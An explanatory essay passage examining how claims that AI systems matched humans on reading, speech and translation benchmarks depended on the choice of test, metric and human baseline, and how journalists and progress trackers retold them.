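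A program wrote the first draft of each sentence. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then combined the altered question with a fake answer of a suitable type, "Central Park", to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that was still ungrammatical or conflicted with the right answer.

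Jia and Liang ran two versions of the test on 1,000 questions. In the first, they added one of the approved sentences at random. In the second, they tried up to five sentences for each question and counted only the one that did the most damage. These are the F1 scores, with the models' average for the random sentence calculated from their individual results:

| | Original paragraph | Random added sentence | Most damaging sentence |
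|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The random sentence gives the fairer comparison, because someone who faces up to five versions of a question will probably make a careless mistake on one, even if the added sentences don't confuse them. With one random sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost almost 29.

Jia and Liang concluded that the models could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. In another test, on four models, they added ten words of gibberish chosen to lower the models' scores as much as possible, and the average F1 fell to 6.7%.

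Neither of the January 2018 systems was among the 16 tested, and the best of those scored 81.1 on the original paragraphs, well below the 88.5 of Microsoft's system. Newer designs could have been more robust. Two versions of the Mnemonic Reader model did about 6 points better than the rest with the most damaging sentence, but even they lost more than 30 points. The record-breaking systems therefore very likely had the same weakness.

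The experiment is relevant to ordinary use because real documents often contain nearly identical sentences. A car manual may give the tire pressure for three models in three similar sentences, and a system that matches words can easily pick the wrong one. However, nobody would write the experiment's sentences in a car manual, and a system can be useful even if someone can deliberately fool it.

### Hiding the question or the paragraph

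The systems may also have needed to read very little to score well. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on five reading tests with either the question or the passage hidden. If a model can answer without seeing the question, a high score on the test is weak evidence of comprehension.

Models could answer many of the questions in some well-known tests without seeing all of the material. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles, models that saw only the passage got more than half of the answers right. In a test based on children's books, models did about as well with only the last of 20 sentences as with all 20. Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD to be better constructed than these tests.

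This counts in favor of the January 2018 results. The systems were connecting the question with the paragraph, as they had to in order to do well on SQuAD, though the distracting sentences showed how crude that connection could be.

### Questions with no answer

In June 2018, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed Merity's objection by introducing SQuAD 2.0, which combined the existing questions with more than 50,000 new ones that their paragraphs do not answer. Workers wrote the new questions to look like answerable ones. For example, one paragraph on wildlife law mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and a worker asked for the treaty's name. A system that looks for the nearest legal-sounding name will give the Act, but the correct response is to give no answer.

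A strong system that scored 86% F1 on the old test scored only 66% on the new one. The leaderboards for the two versions also show how successive models, each working alone and not in an ensemble, compared with people. All scores are F1:

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | Compared with people | SQuAD 2.0 | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's SLQA+ | 87.0 (January 2018) | −4.2 | 74.4 (August 2018) | −15.0 |
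| Microsoft's nlnet | 90.1 (September 2018) | −1.1 | 77.1 (September 2018) | −12.4 |
| Google's BERT | 91.8 (October 2018) | +0.6 | 83.1 (November 2018) | −6.4 |
| XLNet, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University | 95.1 (May 2019) | +3.9 | 89.1 (May 2019) | −0.3 |

Alibaba's model scored close to the human level when every question had an answer, but far below it when some did not. The company must have altered the model between the two entries to let it decline to answer, but a gap of 15 points is much too large for that change to explain.

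The human baseline for SQuAD 2.0 was also stronger. Declerck and colleagues report that workers were advised to spend a minute on each question instead of 24 seconds, and were paid $10.50 an hour instead of $9. The researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the most common one as the human answer, so one person's odd choice of where an answer began or ended no longer counted as a human error.

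On 20 March 2019, an ensemble based on BERT, from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese speech company iFLYTEK, became the first system to pass the human scores on SQuAD 2.0. It scored 87.1 on exact match and 89.5 on F1, compared with 86.8 and 89.5 for people, a lead of 0.02 points on F1. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, systems took 25 months from the first results to reach the human F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 and 10 months on SQuAD 2.0.

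### BERT and a better human baseline

BERT, which Google introduced in October 2018, changed how researchers built such systems. Earlier models learned to answer questions mainly from SQuAD's own examples. Google first trained BERT on a large amount of ordinary text with some words hidden, so that it learned to predict each missing word from the words on both sides. BERT then needed only a little further training to answer SQuAD questions.

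Microsoft Research Asia reached the human F1 score slightly earlier. On 9 September 2018 its nlnet ensemble came within 0.02 points of it, and on 26 September a new version passed it with 91.7. Nine days later a BERT ensemble scored 93.2. BERT also beat the human score on both measures as a single model, whereas the claim of January 2018 had depended on ensembles and on one measure.

The comparison still depended on hurried workers. To get a stronger human baseline, the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on Miller and colleagues' team took the test themselves. Each first answered 500 practice questions and checked the results against the reference answers, which taught them how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes. Models learn similar things from the training data, but the original workers had received no feedback.

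The researchers then answered about 1,000 of the original development questions with an average F1 of 95.1, nearly 4 points above the official human score. The gain probably comes partly from practice with the format and partly from greater care. The researchers were also highly educated, so they represent skilled readers better than average ones. The two systems of January 2018 scored about 6.5 points below this baseline, and no machine matched it until XLNet in May 2019.

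Miller and colleagues also tested whether some models had succeeded by luck or by gradually adapting to the hidden test, since teams had submitted hundreds of models to it. They collected new questions on other Wikipedia articles, following the original procedure closely, and ran more than 100 of the submitted models on them. Scores fell only slightly and the models kept nearly the same order, so the gains on SQuAD reflected real improvement at answering this kind of question about Wikipedia. The practiced humans' score also fell, by 2.7 points, so the new questions were probably a little harder.

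### News, Reddit posts and product reviews

The same study shows what happened when the text was not from Wikipedia. Miller and colleagues used the same procedure to collect about 10,000 questions each on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The table gives the average drop in F1 from the original test:

| | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon reviews |
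|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| Practiced humans | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

XLNet had tied with the practiced humans on SQuAD at 95.1. On Amazon reviews it scored 81.7 and they scored 92.1.

The January 2018 systems would probably have scored below practiced humans on Amazon reviews. An older model that scored 85.9 on SQuAD got 69.2 on the reviews, and a version of BERT that scored 92.7 on SQuAD got 80.8. A system with a SQuAD F1 of 88.5 would fall between the two, perhaps at around 74, which is 18 points below the humans.

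The researchers could not explain the drops by answer type or by the amount of reasoning the questions required. Training on more varied data helped some models. The best of these beat every model trained only on SQuAD on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, but it also scored well below humans.

This is a more serious limitation than the distracting sentences for anyone who wanted to use machine reading in 2018. The questions were of the same kind, the answer was still always in the paragraph, and ordinary people had written the text without trying to fool a machine. The text Alibaba planned to process was more like customers' messages and product reviews than encyclopedia articles.

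These dates show how long machines took to reach each human standard after the two companies' announcements:

| Human standard | First machine to match or pass it | Time after January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | Microsoft's r-net+, January 2018 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | Microsoft's nlnet, September 2018 | Eight months |
| SQuAD 2.0, both measures | BERT-based ensemble, March 2019 | 14 months |
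| SQuAD 1.1, F1 of practiced humans | XLNet, May 2019 | 16 months |
| Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, F1 of practiced humans | None of the models tested by April 2020 | Over two years |

### From SQuAD to search engines and assistants

Microsoft said it had already put earlier versions of its SQuAD models into its search engine, Bing, to give direct answers as well as links. Alibaba said it had used the underlying technology for several years to answer customers' questions during its annual shopping festival. Neither company published accuracy figures for these uses, so the products' performance cannot be compared with people's.

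Google brought BERT into its search engine in October 2019, a year after the model's first SQuAD results. Google said BERT would help it understand about one in ten English-language searches in the United States, especially longer ones in which a small word such as "to" changes the meaning. It also applied BERT to featured snippets, the short extracts above the search results. A snippet resembles a SQuAD answer because both are copied from a text. But the search engine must first find a suitable page, and the page may be wrong.

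SQuAD scores became a poor guide to usefulness once assistants began to write their own answers. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which ChatGPT did 20% worse on SQuAD 2.0 than the best specialized systems. By then ChatGPT had millions of users, and the specialized systems could only highlight spans of text. Part of ChatGPT's deficit may have come from the scoring, which penalizes a correct answer written as a full sentence.

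Today's assistants do much more than SQuAD required. They search for sources, select which to use, combine them and write an answer in new words, and an error at any stage can make the answer wrong. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%.

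The assistants produced those answers in May and June 2025, so newer models may do better. The journalists did not mark human answers written under the same conditions, so the study cannot show how far the assistants were from human performance. But SQuAD could not detect the most common fault, poor sourcing, because every system received the right paragraph in advance.

The January 2018 result correctly suggested that machines would soon match people at finding a stated fact in a clean encyclopedia paragraph. Within 16 months they had done so by every human standard measured on SQuAD, much faster than the roughly six years that speech recognition products needed to match paid transcribers on Switchboard calls. But the result was a poor guide to performance in the uses that Microsoft and Alibaba described, such as searching legal documents or answering patients' questions. In those uses the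 text is messier, the answer may be missing or spread over several pages, and the person asking often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

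## How journalists, progress trackers and forecasters read the announcements

Few people read the papers behind the four announcements. Most heard about the results from a company's post or a news story, and many later saw them again on a chart of AI progress. Each retelling could omit a detail that limited the claim, such as the name of the test, the kind of sentence tested, or the measure on which the machine had won.

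### Google's translation launch

In their conclusion, Wu and colleagues compared the system with average bilingual translators only on "some of our test sets". Le and Schuster opened the launch post with the improvement over the old system, and did not mention human translators in that opening. They said the test sentences came from Wikipedia and news sites but not that they were simple, so Google's own post was the first to omit that the result was limited to simple sentences.

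Scientific American's *Deep Learning Boosts Google Translate Tool*, reprinted from the journal Nature, restored missing context the same day. It reported that the system approached human accuracy only for some language pairs, that Chinese to English lagged behind, and that the researchers thought the test's significance was limited by its use of simple, well-crafted sentences. The reporter also asked outside experts. Yoshua Bengio, who had read the paper, praised the engineering and the "pretty amazing results". Jürgen Schmidhuber did not expect machines to truly match human translators until they could also learn from sight and other senses. The story's one misleading detail, which came from Google, was the subheading's reference to a 60% cut in the error rate, since nobody had counted errors.

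Other outlets claimed more than Google had. The Week's *Google Translate 'now almost as good as a human'* attributed the comparison to the company, but the launch post made no such general claim. The article gave average scores of 5.1 for human translators, 5.0 for the new system and 3.6 for the old one, without naming a language pair. SiliconANGLE's *Google says it has almost cracked language translation* (2016) gave the same three scores for Spanish to English. These scores do not match the averages in the revised paper, so they probably come from earlier results. Google launched only Chinese to English that day, and human translators lead by 0.37 points for that pair in the revised paper, nearly four times the gap in The Week's scores.

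SiliconANGLE described the 60% reduction in errors as making the tool "60 percent more accurate", but the average score for Chinese-to-English translation rose by only 15%.

In the trade press, Slator's *Google Neural Machine Translation* quoted the researchers' remark that human and machine translations were "nearly indistinguishable" in some cases, but left out the words that followed, which limited the remark to simple, isolated sentences. Eighteen months later, Slator contrasted Google's "carefully hedged" claim with Microsoft's bolder one.

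### Microsoft's speech result

Xiong and colleagues name the NIST test set in their abstract and give error rates for both its Switchboard and its CallHome calls. Microsoft did not name a test in the headline or opening sentence of its announcement, and did not mention CallHome anywhere.

The Next Web's *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016) followed the opening of Microsoft's announcement and didn't mention Switchboard or telephones, though it did repeat the warning that real-world noise remained a problem. Popular Science's *A Speech Recognition System Has Reached Human Parity* went beyond Microsoft's claim by comparing the system to two people understanding each other in conversation, whereas Microsoft had measured transcribers who heard fragments of one side of a call.

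Several outlets were more skeptical:

- Constellation Research's *Microsoft Claims to Have Reached Human Parity for Speech Recognition* (2016) warned that the system was still in the laboratory and that Microsoft had not tested it in a crowded room or a car.
- BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Claims Speech Recognition ‘Parity’* (2016) put the key word in quotation marks and reported the CallHome figure that Microsoft's post had omitted. However, it mistook CallHome for a test of whether the system could understand open-ended conversations.
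- Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s Speech Recognition Tech Achieves Human Parity* added "Sort Of" to its headline. The reporter had found the paper's breakdown of errors and noticed that the machine replaced more words while people left more out. He argued that a machine's transcript could therefore be more confusing than a person's with the same error rate.

Mansfield and colleagues confirmed this difference in a 2021 statistical analysis. Tom's Hardware defined "deletion" incorrectly, but its main criticism was right, and any reporter could have made it by reading the paper.

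None of these 2016 headlines named Switchboard. Some coverage of the August 2017 follow-up was more precise. Xconomy's *Microsoft Can Recognize Speech as Well as Humans on Switchboard Task* named the test and explained that other researchers had since lowered the human error rate to 5.1%. Its reporter also timed himself and took about 2.6 minutes to transcribe each minute of an interview. IBM's transcribers had spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio in the first pass alone, which gives some idea of the extra care behind the stricter baseline.

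### The SQuAD announcements

Stanford's SQuAD leaderboard showed two scores for each system, and the machines had passed people on only one, exact match. Alizila mentioned SQuAD and exact match in its second paragraph, but neither in its headline. Microsoft's headline, still listed on its *News & features* page, described an AI that can read a document and answer questions "as well as a person". The post itself opened with the more cautious "about as well as a human" in the version reproduced in CDRinfo's *Microsoft AI Can Read a Document and Answer Questions About it* (2018). Fox Business then ran the headline *Microsoft Created AI That Reads Just as Well as Humans*, which also left out the document and the questions.

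In a 2017 post about its work on machine reading, Microsoft had already reported a warning from one of its own researchers, Furu Wei. He said that even a system that did about as well as a person on SQuAD would not truly read and comprehend as a person does.

Fortune ran Bloomberg's story nearly unchanged but under a different headline. Bloomberg's headline referred to a "reading test", while Fortune's compared the machine with "you". Because the text was nearly the same, that difference came from the newsrooms and not from the companies' posts. The Financial Times specified the Stanford test in a headline of similar length, "Alibaba and Microsoft systems beat humans in Stanford reading test".

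Bloomberg reported that the model had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, not the hidden test. Bloomberg and CNN both gave the scores without mentioning that there was a second measure. CNN's story ran on the website of WTKR, a local television station, as *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018).

The claims about jobs grew as news outlets repeated them. Alibaba's Luo Si had said the technology could reduce the need for human input in customer service, museum tutorials and answers to patients. CNN reported him as acknowledging that a significant number of workers would probably lose their jobs. Li's article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, *Artificial intelligence bot beats humans at reading in a first for machines*, described the result as paving the way for bots to replace customer service staff. Newsweek's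 headline, preserved in Georgia Tech's *Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans*, included the words "millions of jobs at risk".

### Coverage that disputed the SQuAD claim

Journalists began correcting the claims within days. AceReader's *Artificial Intelligence and Reading Comprehension* lists a Washington Post report of 16 January, whose headline added that the models still had "a ways to go", and a Verge report from the next day that began "No, machines can't read better than humans". On 30 January Full Fact judged the result an academic milestone of little practical importance. It also questioned Alibaba's statement that no machine had done this before, pointing out that IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and had to search far more text to do so.

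The Associated Press article *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018) was one of the more careful accounts. It referred to an "estimated human score" and quoted Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, as saying that computers were still a long way from reading general text as people do.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the AP that a machine could not do better than people on this test because people decide what counts as correct. He is right that the score cannot show that a machine reads better than the people who wrote the answers. But a machine can still match the group's answers more often than one hurried worker does.

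Skeptical articles also made mistakes. The Next Web pointed out that such tiny margins hardly put millions of jobs at stake, but it wrongly said the AI could search all of Wikipedia, when each question came with a single paragraph. The AP questioned the new parity claim, yet reported that machines had already "bested people" in a speech recognition competition the year before. There had been no such competition, and Microsoft's 2017 result had only equalled a human error rate that IBM had published.

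### Microsoft's translation result

The translation paper's title specified the languages, the direction of translation and the type of text, which was news. Microsoft's main post included all three in its opening, but the opening of its product blog post didn't mention that the text was news.

News headlines varied in the same way. Windows Central's *Microsoft researchers say they've hit an AI milestone for Chinese-to-English translation* attributed the claim, and the article named the test set. Digital News Asia's *Microsoft’s Chinese-to-English translation AI matches human performance* didn't specify that the result was for news text. The headline in Madhyamam, an Indian news site, left out the languages too and credited Microsoft's "AI translator" with human performance. Below their headlines, both articles repeated Arul Menezes's explanation that the team had chosen a best-case situation.

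Slator complained that within 24 hours TechCrunch, GeekWire, TechRadar and ZDNet had taken Microsoft's parity claim at face value. This is too harsh on GeekWire, which called the language pair "low-hanging fruit" because so much training data exists for it and noted that general news contains little specialist vocabulary. But neither point concerns the evaluation. Slator's reporter examined the scores and noticed that, by Microsoft's rule, Sogou's older system had also reached parity with the original WMT translations. That was a better reason for doubt than any of the cautions in Microsoft's post, and Slator reported it months before researchers published their re-evaluations.

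### Who added the exaggeration

The table shows where each limit first disappeared on the way from the research to the news:

| Result | Limit | First dropped by |
|---|---|---|
| Google translation | The sentences were simple | Google's launch post |
| Google translation | Close to human quality only on some test sets | News stories |
| Microsoft speech | Recorded telephone calls from one test | The opening of Microsoft's post |
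| SQuAD | Machines led on only one of two measures | Both companies' posts |
| SQuAD | The result was a test score | Both companies' headlines |
| Microsoft translation | Single sentences from the news | Microsoft's product blog |

The companies dropped most of the limits on their claims, and journalists then made some claims even broader. The clearest additions by journalists were the general comparison between Google Translate and people, Popular Science's description of two people talking, and the claim about millions of jobs. These articles are examples, not a representative sample, so they cannot show what share of all coverage was misleading.

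Research on health news supports the idea that the wording of an announcement affects how journalists report it. In *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original journal articles and 668 news stories. About a third of the releases they could check claimed cause and effect more strongly than the article did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. They found little evidence that exaggerated releases received more coverage.

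The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists might each have exaggerated a striking finding independently. The study also covered universities and medicine, whereas technology companies announce results that help to sell their products.

A bigger difficulty is that the study treats the journal article as accurate, when part of the overstatement, especially for the speech result, was already in the research paper. A headline about "human parity" in speech would not count as exaggerated, because the paper's title and abstract made the same claim. The method would catch the missing test name but not a weak human baseline.

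### How the results entered the record of progress

People later cited the claims as established facts. Microsoft opened its 2017 post on machine reading by stating that it could already recognize the words in a conversation about as well as a person, although IBM had disputed this a few months after the original claim. Hassan and colleagues began their translation paper by listing Switchboard among the tasks on which machines had reached or surpassed human performance.

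The AI Index, an annual survey of AI that began at Stanford University, keeps a list of such milestones. Its first report, in November 2017, placed Microsoft and IBM close to human parity in speech recognition, but only in "the limited Switchboard domain". It warned that a small change to a task can ruin a machine's performance. A person who reads Chinese characters will probably understand spoken Chinese and know something about Chinese culture, while a machine would need a separate system for each.

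The 2018 report added Microsoft's translation system and described its translations of news stories from Chinese to English as human-level in quality. The entry named the test set but omitted two re-evaluations that had already disputed the result. It also referred to "news stories", although Microsoft had tested the system on single sentences.

In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, launched *AI Progress Measurement*, a public page that plotted results on dozens of tests, with a line for human performance where a figure existed. It listed SQuAD's exact match and F1 separately, each with its own human score. Readers could therefore see a machine above the human line on one chart and below it on the other, a limit that both companies had left out.

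The best-known picture of these results appears in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). It shows six tests of handwriting, speech, images and language, including Switchboard and both versions of SQuAD. Kiela and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the first system on each test sits at −1 and people sit at 0:

position = (machine's score − human score) / (human score − first system's score)

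Each line on the chart climbs towards zero and most cross it, with the lines for newer tests climbing faster. Kiela and colleagues used the chart to argue that tests stop being useful too quickly, since models that beat the human score still fail on simple examples. They proposed that people keep writing new questions that the latest models get wrong. Our World in Data, which publishes charts on global trends, redrew the chart under a title about how rapidly AI capabilities had improved, and many readers know only that version.

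The single line at zero hides how differently the human scores were obtained. The Switchboard scores came from paid transcribers, and the SQuAD 1.1 scores came from online workers who had about 24 seconds per question. The human error rate usually cited for ImageNet, the image test, is 5.1%, and it comes from one trained person who labelled 1,500 pictures. A second person got 12% wrong on a smaller set, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015).

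The formula shows how much this matters. The calculations below assume a first error rate of 14% for Switchboard, converted to accuracy, and use the scores of Stanford's first model for SQuAD, which were 40.4 on exact match and 51.0 on F1:

| Microsoft's result | Human score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2016 (5.8% errors) | 5.9% errors, Microsoft's vendor | +0.01 |
| Speech, 2016 (5.8% errors) | 5.1% errors, IBM's best transcriber | −0.08 |
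| SQuAD, January 2018 (82.65 exact match) | 82.3, online workers | +0.01 |
| SQuAD, January 2018 (88.5 F1) | 91.2, online workers | −0.07 |
| SQuAD, January 2018 (88.5 F1) | 95.1, practiced researchers | −0.15 |

The same two systems score above or below the human baseline depending on the measure and on which people they are compared with. The steep climb from −1 appears under every baseline, so the chart is good evidence that progress was fast, but it does not reliably show the year in which machines overtook people. It contains no translation test, so it cannot support the 2016 and 2018 claims of parity in translation.

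### What AI researchers had forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey that asked AI researchers, months before Google's launch, when machines would reach similar goals. The survey went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each person answered questions about only a few of the 32 milestones, so each median forecast is based on a few dozen opinions.

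The survey counted a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. A product did not have to exist. Three milestones are close to the subjects of the announcements:

- Translation had to be "about as good as a human who is fluent in both languages" but unskilled at translating. This had to hold "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The median estimate for an even chance was eight years, or 2024.
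- Transcription had to cover speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" and match what "a typical human can" do. The median was 7.8 years, also 2024.
- For factual questions, a machine had to find the answers to any "easily Googleable" question on the internet and do better than an expert with internet access. The median was 7.2 years, or 2023.

If a benchmark claim is enough to count as a pass, machines passed transcription in October 2016, factual questions in January 2018 and translation by March 2018. The researchers' forecasts would then look five to eight years too late.

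Neither company's test was broad enough to meet the survey's full wording. Google's 2016 test compared machine translations with those of people fluent in both languages, which is almost exactly the survey's standard, but it covered only three language pairs and two kinds of text. Microsoft's 2018 test covered one translation direction and one kind of text. At WMT, machines did not equal professional translations from English into several popular languages until 2024 or 2025, and in 2025 they were still slightly behind in Egyptian Arabic. Amateurs are easier to match than professionals, so machines probably met the survey's standard for most popular languages somewhat earlier, which makes 2024 a good forecast.

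Microsoft's speech test was harder than the survey's milestone because it compared the machine with professionals instead of typical people, but easier because the calls had little noise and the two sides of each call were on separate channels. A model from September 2022 equalled ordinary listeners on a single voice in noise, though that experiment did not vary accents systematically. If a "noisy environment" includes a party with several people talking at once, nobody has shown that machines have reached the milestone. The forecast of 2024 was therefore either slightly late or too early, depending on how much noise the milestone requires.

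Results on SQuAD do not meet the survey's third milestone, because the hard part of that question was finding the answer on the internet, and SQuAD gave systems the right paragraph.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's October 2023 round, which polled 2,778 researchers, repeated the 32 original milestones and added seven. For nearly all 39, the typical forecast gave at least an even chance within ten years. The list still included translation and transcription, at least five years after the companies had announced parity. Anyone scoring these forecasts first has to decide whether "as well as a human" means a result on one test set or performance across the conditions in the question. For translation, that choice changes the date the milestone counts as met by about six years.

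## How the human baseline and the metric decided the four results

In all four cases, a different but reasonable choice of people, text or score would have changed what the company could announce. The last row of this table gives the result of a stricter test.

| | Google translation, 2016 | Microsoft speech, 2016 | SQuAD, January 2018 | Microsoft translation, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Translators fluent in both languages | A commercial vendor's transcribers | Paid online workers | One vendor's professional translators |
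| What they worked from | Single, simple sentences | Short clips of one side of a call | A question and its paragraph | Whole news articles |
| Effort | Not reported | One pass and one check | About 24 seconds a question | From scratch, without online translation tools |
| Score | Bilingual raters' marks, 0 to 6 | Word error rate | Exact match | Bilingual raters' marks for accuracy, 0 to 100 |
| Margin | People ahead by 0.06 to 0.39 | Machine ahead by 0.1 points on Switchboard, 0.3 on CallHome | Machine ahead by 0.35 points (Microsoft) and 0.14 (Alibaba) | Machine ahead by 0.5, not significant |
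| Stricter test | Against a perfect 6, the "error reduction" falls from 58–87% to 25–49% | Against IBM's best transcriber, machine behind by 0.7 and 4.2 points | On F1, machines behind by 2.7 and 2.6 points, and by about 6.5 against practiced researchers | On articles written in Chinese, with sentences in order, machine behind by 3.8 |

Three of the announcements reported that the machine matched or outperformed people. In all three, one change to the test would shift the result by much more than the margin between them. For example, using IBM's best transcriber instead of Microsoft's vendor as the human baseline lowers the human error rate by eight times the machine's lead on Switchboard and 15 times its lead on CallHome.

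### What each verdict turned on

The speech recognition result depended on how carefully the human transcribers worked. Stolcke and Droppo cautioned that careful transcribers who follow the same rules will agree more often on ambiguous speech, even if they understand the speaker no better. Some of the advantage of IBM's transcribers therefore probably came from knowing the conventions. But the system had presumably learned many of the same conventions from its 2,000 hours of transcribed calls, so it seems fair to teach them to the transcribers too.

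Human translators were ahead of Google's system however one reads the scores. Google's impressive percentage reduction in errors came from a formula that counts the human score as zero error. In 2018, Microsoft's system scored 6.7 points above Sogou's, while the human translation scored only 6.2 points above it. If Microsoft had used Google's formula, it could have claimed a 108% reduction in translation errors compared with Sogou's system, which is impossible because no system can remove more errors than there were. Measured against a perfect score of 100, the same gain is an 18% reduction.

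The 2018 translation result depended on the source text, the missing context and, less certainly, the raters. In Microsoft's own scores, the human translation led by 2.8 points on sentences originally written in Chinese, while the machine led by 0.5 points overall. Including the half of the test originally written in English therefore shifted the result by about 3.3 points in the machine's favor.

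Microsoft had some grounds for using crowd workers as raters. Läubli and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers judged translations much as developers of translation systems did. However, that research used older, weaker systems, and the developers were not usually professional translators. Läubli and colleagues also cite a 2017 study, covering 11 languages, which found that crowd workers were more accepting of machine output than professionals were.

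The SQuAD result depended on which of two scores the companies quoted. People scored about 9 points lower on exact match than on F1, while the two January 2018 systems scored only about 6 points lower. The companies reported only exact match, the measure less favorable to people.

### Choices that helped or hurt the machine

Some choices clearly favored the machine. The speech system had access to a speaker's whole side of the call, the SQuAD systems had training questions and an extra reference answer, and the 2018 raters focused on the accuracy of single sentences.

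Other choices worked against the machine. Google tested a single model, whereas the other three results came from combinations of models. Microsoft's speech researchers adjusted the vendor's text to fit the reference transcript. In 2018 Microsoft commissioned a human translation that scored 6.4 marks higher than the official one, which put the machine at a disadvantage about twice as large as the advantage it gained from the translated source text. Microsoft's test was therefore harder overall than the usual WMT comparison, but the advantage from the translated source text was still large enough to decide the result.

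A few choices look roughly neutral between the system and the human transcribers. Mistakes in the Switchboard reference transcript counted against both. Microsoft's team deleted every "uh" and "um" from the system's output, because these could only add errors under the official rules. Stolcke and Droppo's list of the most common human errors includes no added hesitations, so the clean-up of the vendor's text probably removed them from the human transcripts too.

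### Ordinary work, the best possible work or a typical person

Much of the later argument was about which people a machine should have to match. Each of the three main candidate groups suits a different practical question.

A machine would replace ordinary professional work, so a company choosing between a transcription service and software needs to know how the two compare at normal speed and price. A comparison based on IBM's procedure would not help much, because hardly anyone buys transcripts made that way. But "ordinary" covers a wide range of prices and quality, so a claim to match professionals means little without the price of the work or the time it took.

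The best achievable human work is the right comparison for calling a machine superhuman. It also matters where mistakes have serious consequences, as in a court record, and researchers can use it to find out whether people can still do something that machines can't. But it has no natural limit, as Stolcke and Droppo objected. Researchers can deal with this by fixing the number of people and the hours in advance. They should also choose the people by their past work rather than their scores on the test.

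When a company writes that its system does something "as well as a person", most readers will imagine a typical person. Comparing the system with a typical person also shows whether it can help people who would otherwise do the job themselves or go without. This comparison works for listening and reading, which nearly everyone can do, but it makes no sense for translation from Chinese, since most people would score zero. The SQuAD workers were a poor sample of what typical people can do, because they worked in a hurry.

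For products, ordinary professional work seems the most useful human baseline, provided the developer describes that work. Microsoft's 2016 speech paper largely described it, but the announcement compared the system only with "a person".

### Research on human baselines

Declerck and colleagues examined how human scores were obtained for other well-known tests. Their main example was SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of ten English language tests. By 2023 the best systems outscored people on six of the ten, and the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on the overall leaderboard.

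On almost all of these tests, people and machines did not answer the same set of questions. On six of them, online workers answered 100 randomly chosen questions, while the machines answered the whole test set. On one test of yes-or-no questions, that sample was 3% of the total. The workers scored 89.0%, and the best of five leading systems scored 92.4%. With a sample of 100, chance could easily put the human score 6 points too high or too low, so this comparison cannot show who was ahead.

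Researchers also combined the answers in different ways. For one test they averaged individuals' scores, while for most others they took a majority vote. Suppose five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. A machine that scores 90% could then accurately be called either "superhuman" or "below human level", because it scores higher than each person but lower than their majority vote.

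Pay for the human test-takers ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was unreported for some tests. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the human scores, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

They also found mistakes in the answer keys. One question asked what affects the motion of a moving object, and the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader will get one of these wrong, but a machine trained on similar material may have learned patterns in how the test's makers labeled answers.

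They recommended that researchers train human participants properly, pay them more, describe who they were and publish every individual answer. Publishing every answer is especially useful because others can then work out the best, worst and average human scores. They also wanted systems to explain their answers before anyone called them superhuman. That condition is less convincing for a claim about accuracy because, as they acknowledged, a system can give a right answer with a wrong explanation. They cautioned that without fairer tests, nobody could show that people were still better either.

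Later reporting standards turned some of this advice into checklists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for details about the people in the human baseline, and for a justification of any human score that is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's score. Under that standard, IBM would have had to justify using its best transcriber's score. It also calls for developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

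Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the spring 2025 safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against this standard. Seven of the 23 applicable items were not even partly satisfied by any of the three reports.

In its report, Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. The tests measured knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so a score above the experts' was a warning that readers of Google's report could not see. In 2016 and 2018, by contrast, companies advertised a comparison with people because the result was good news.

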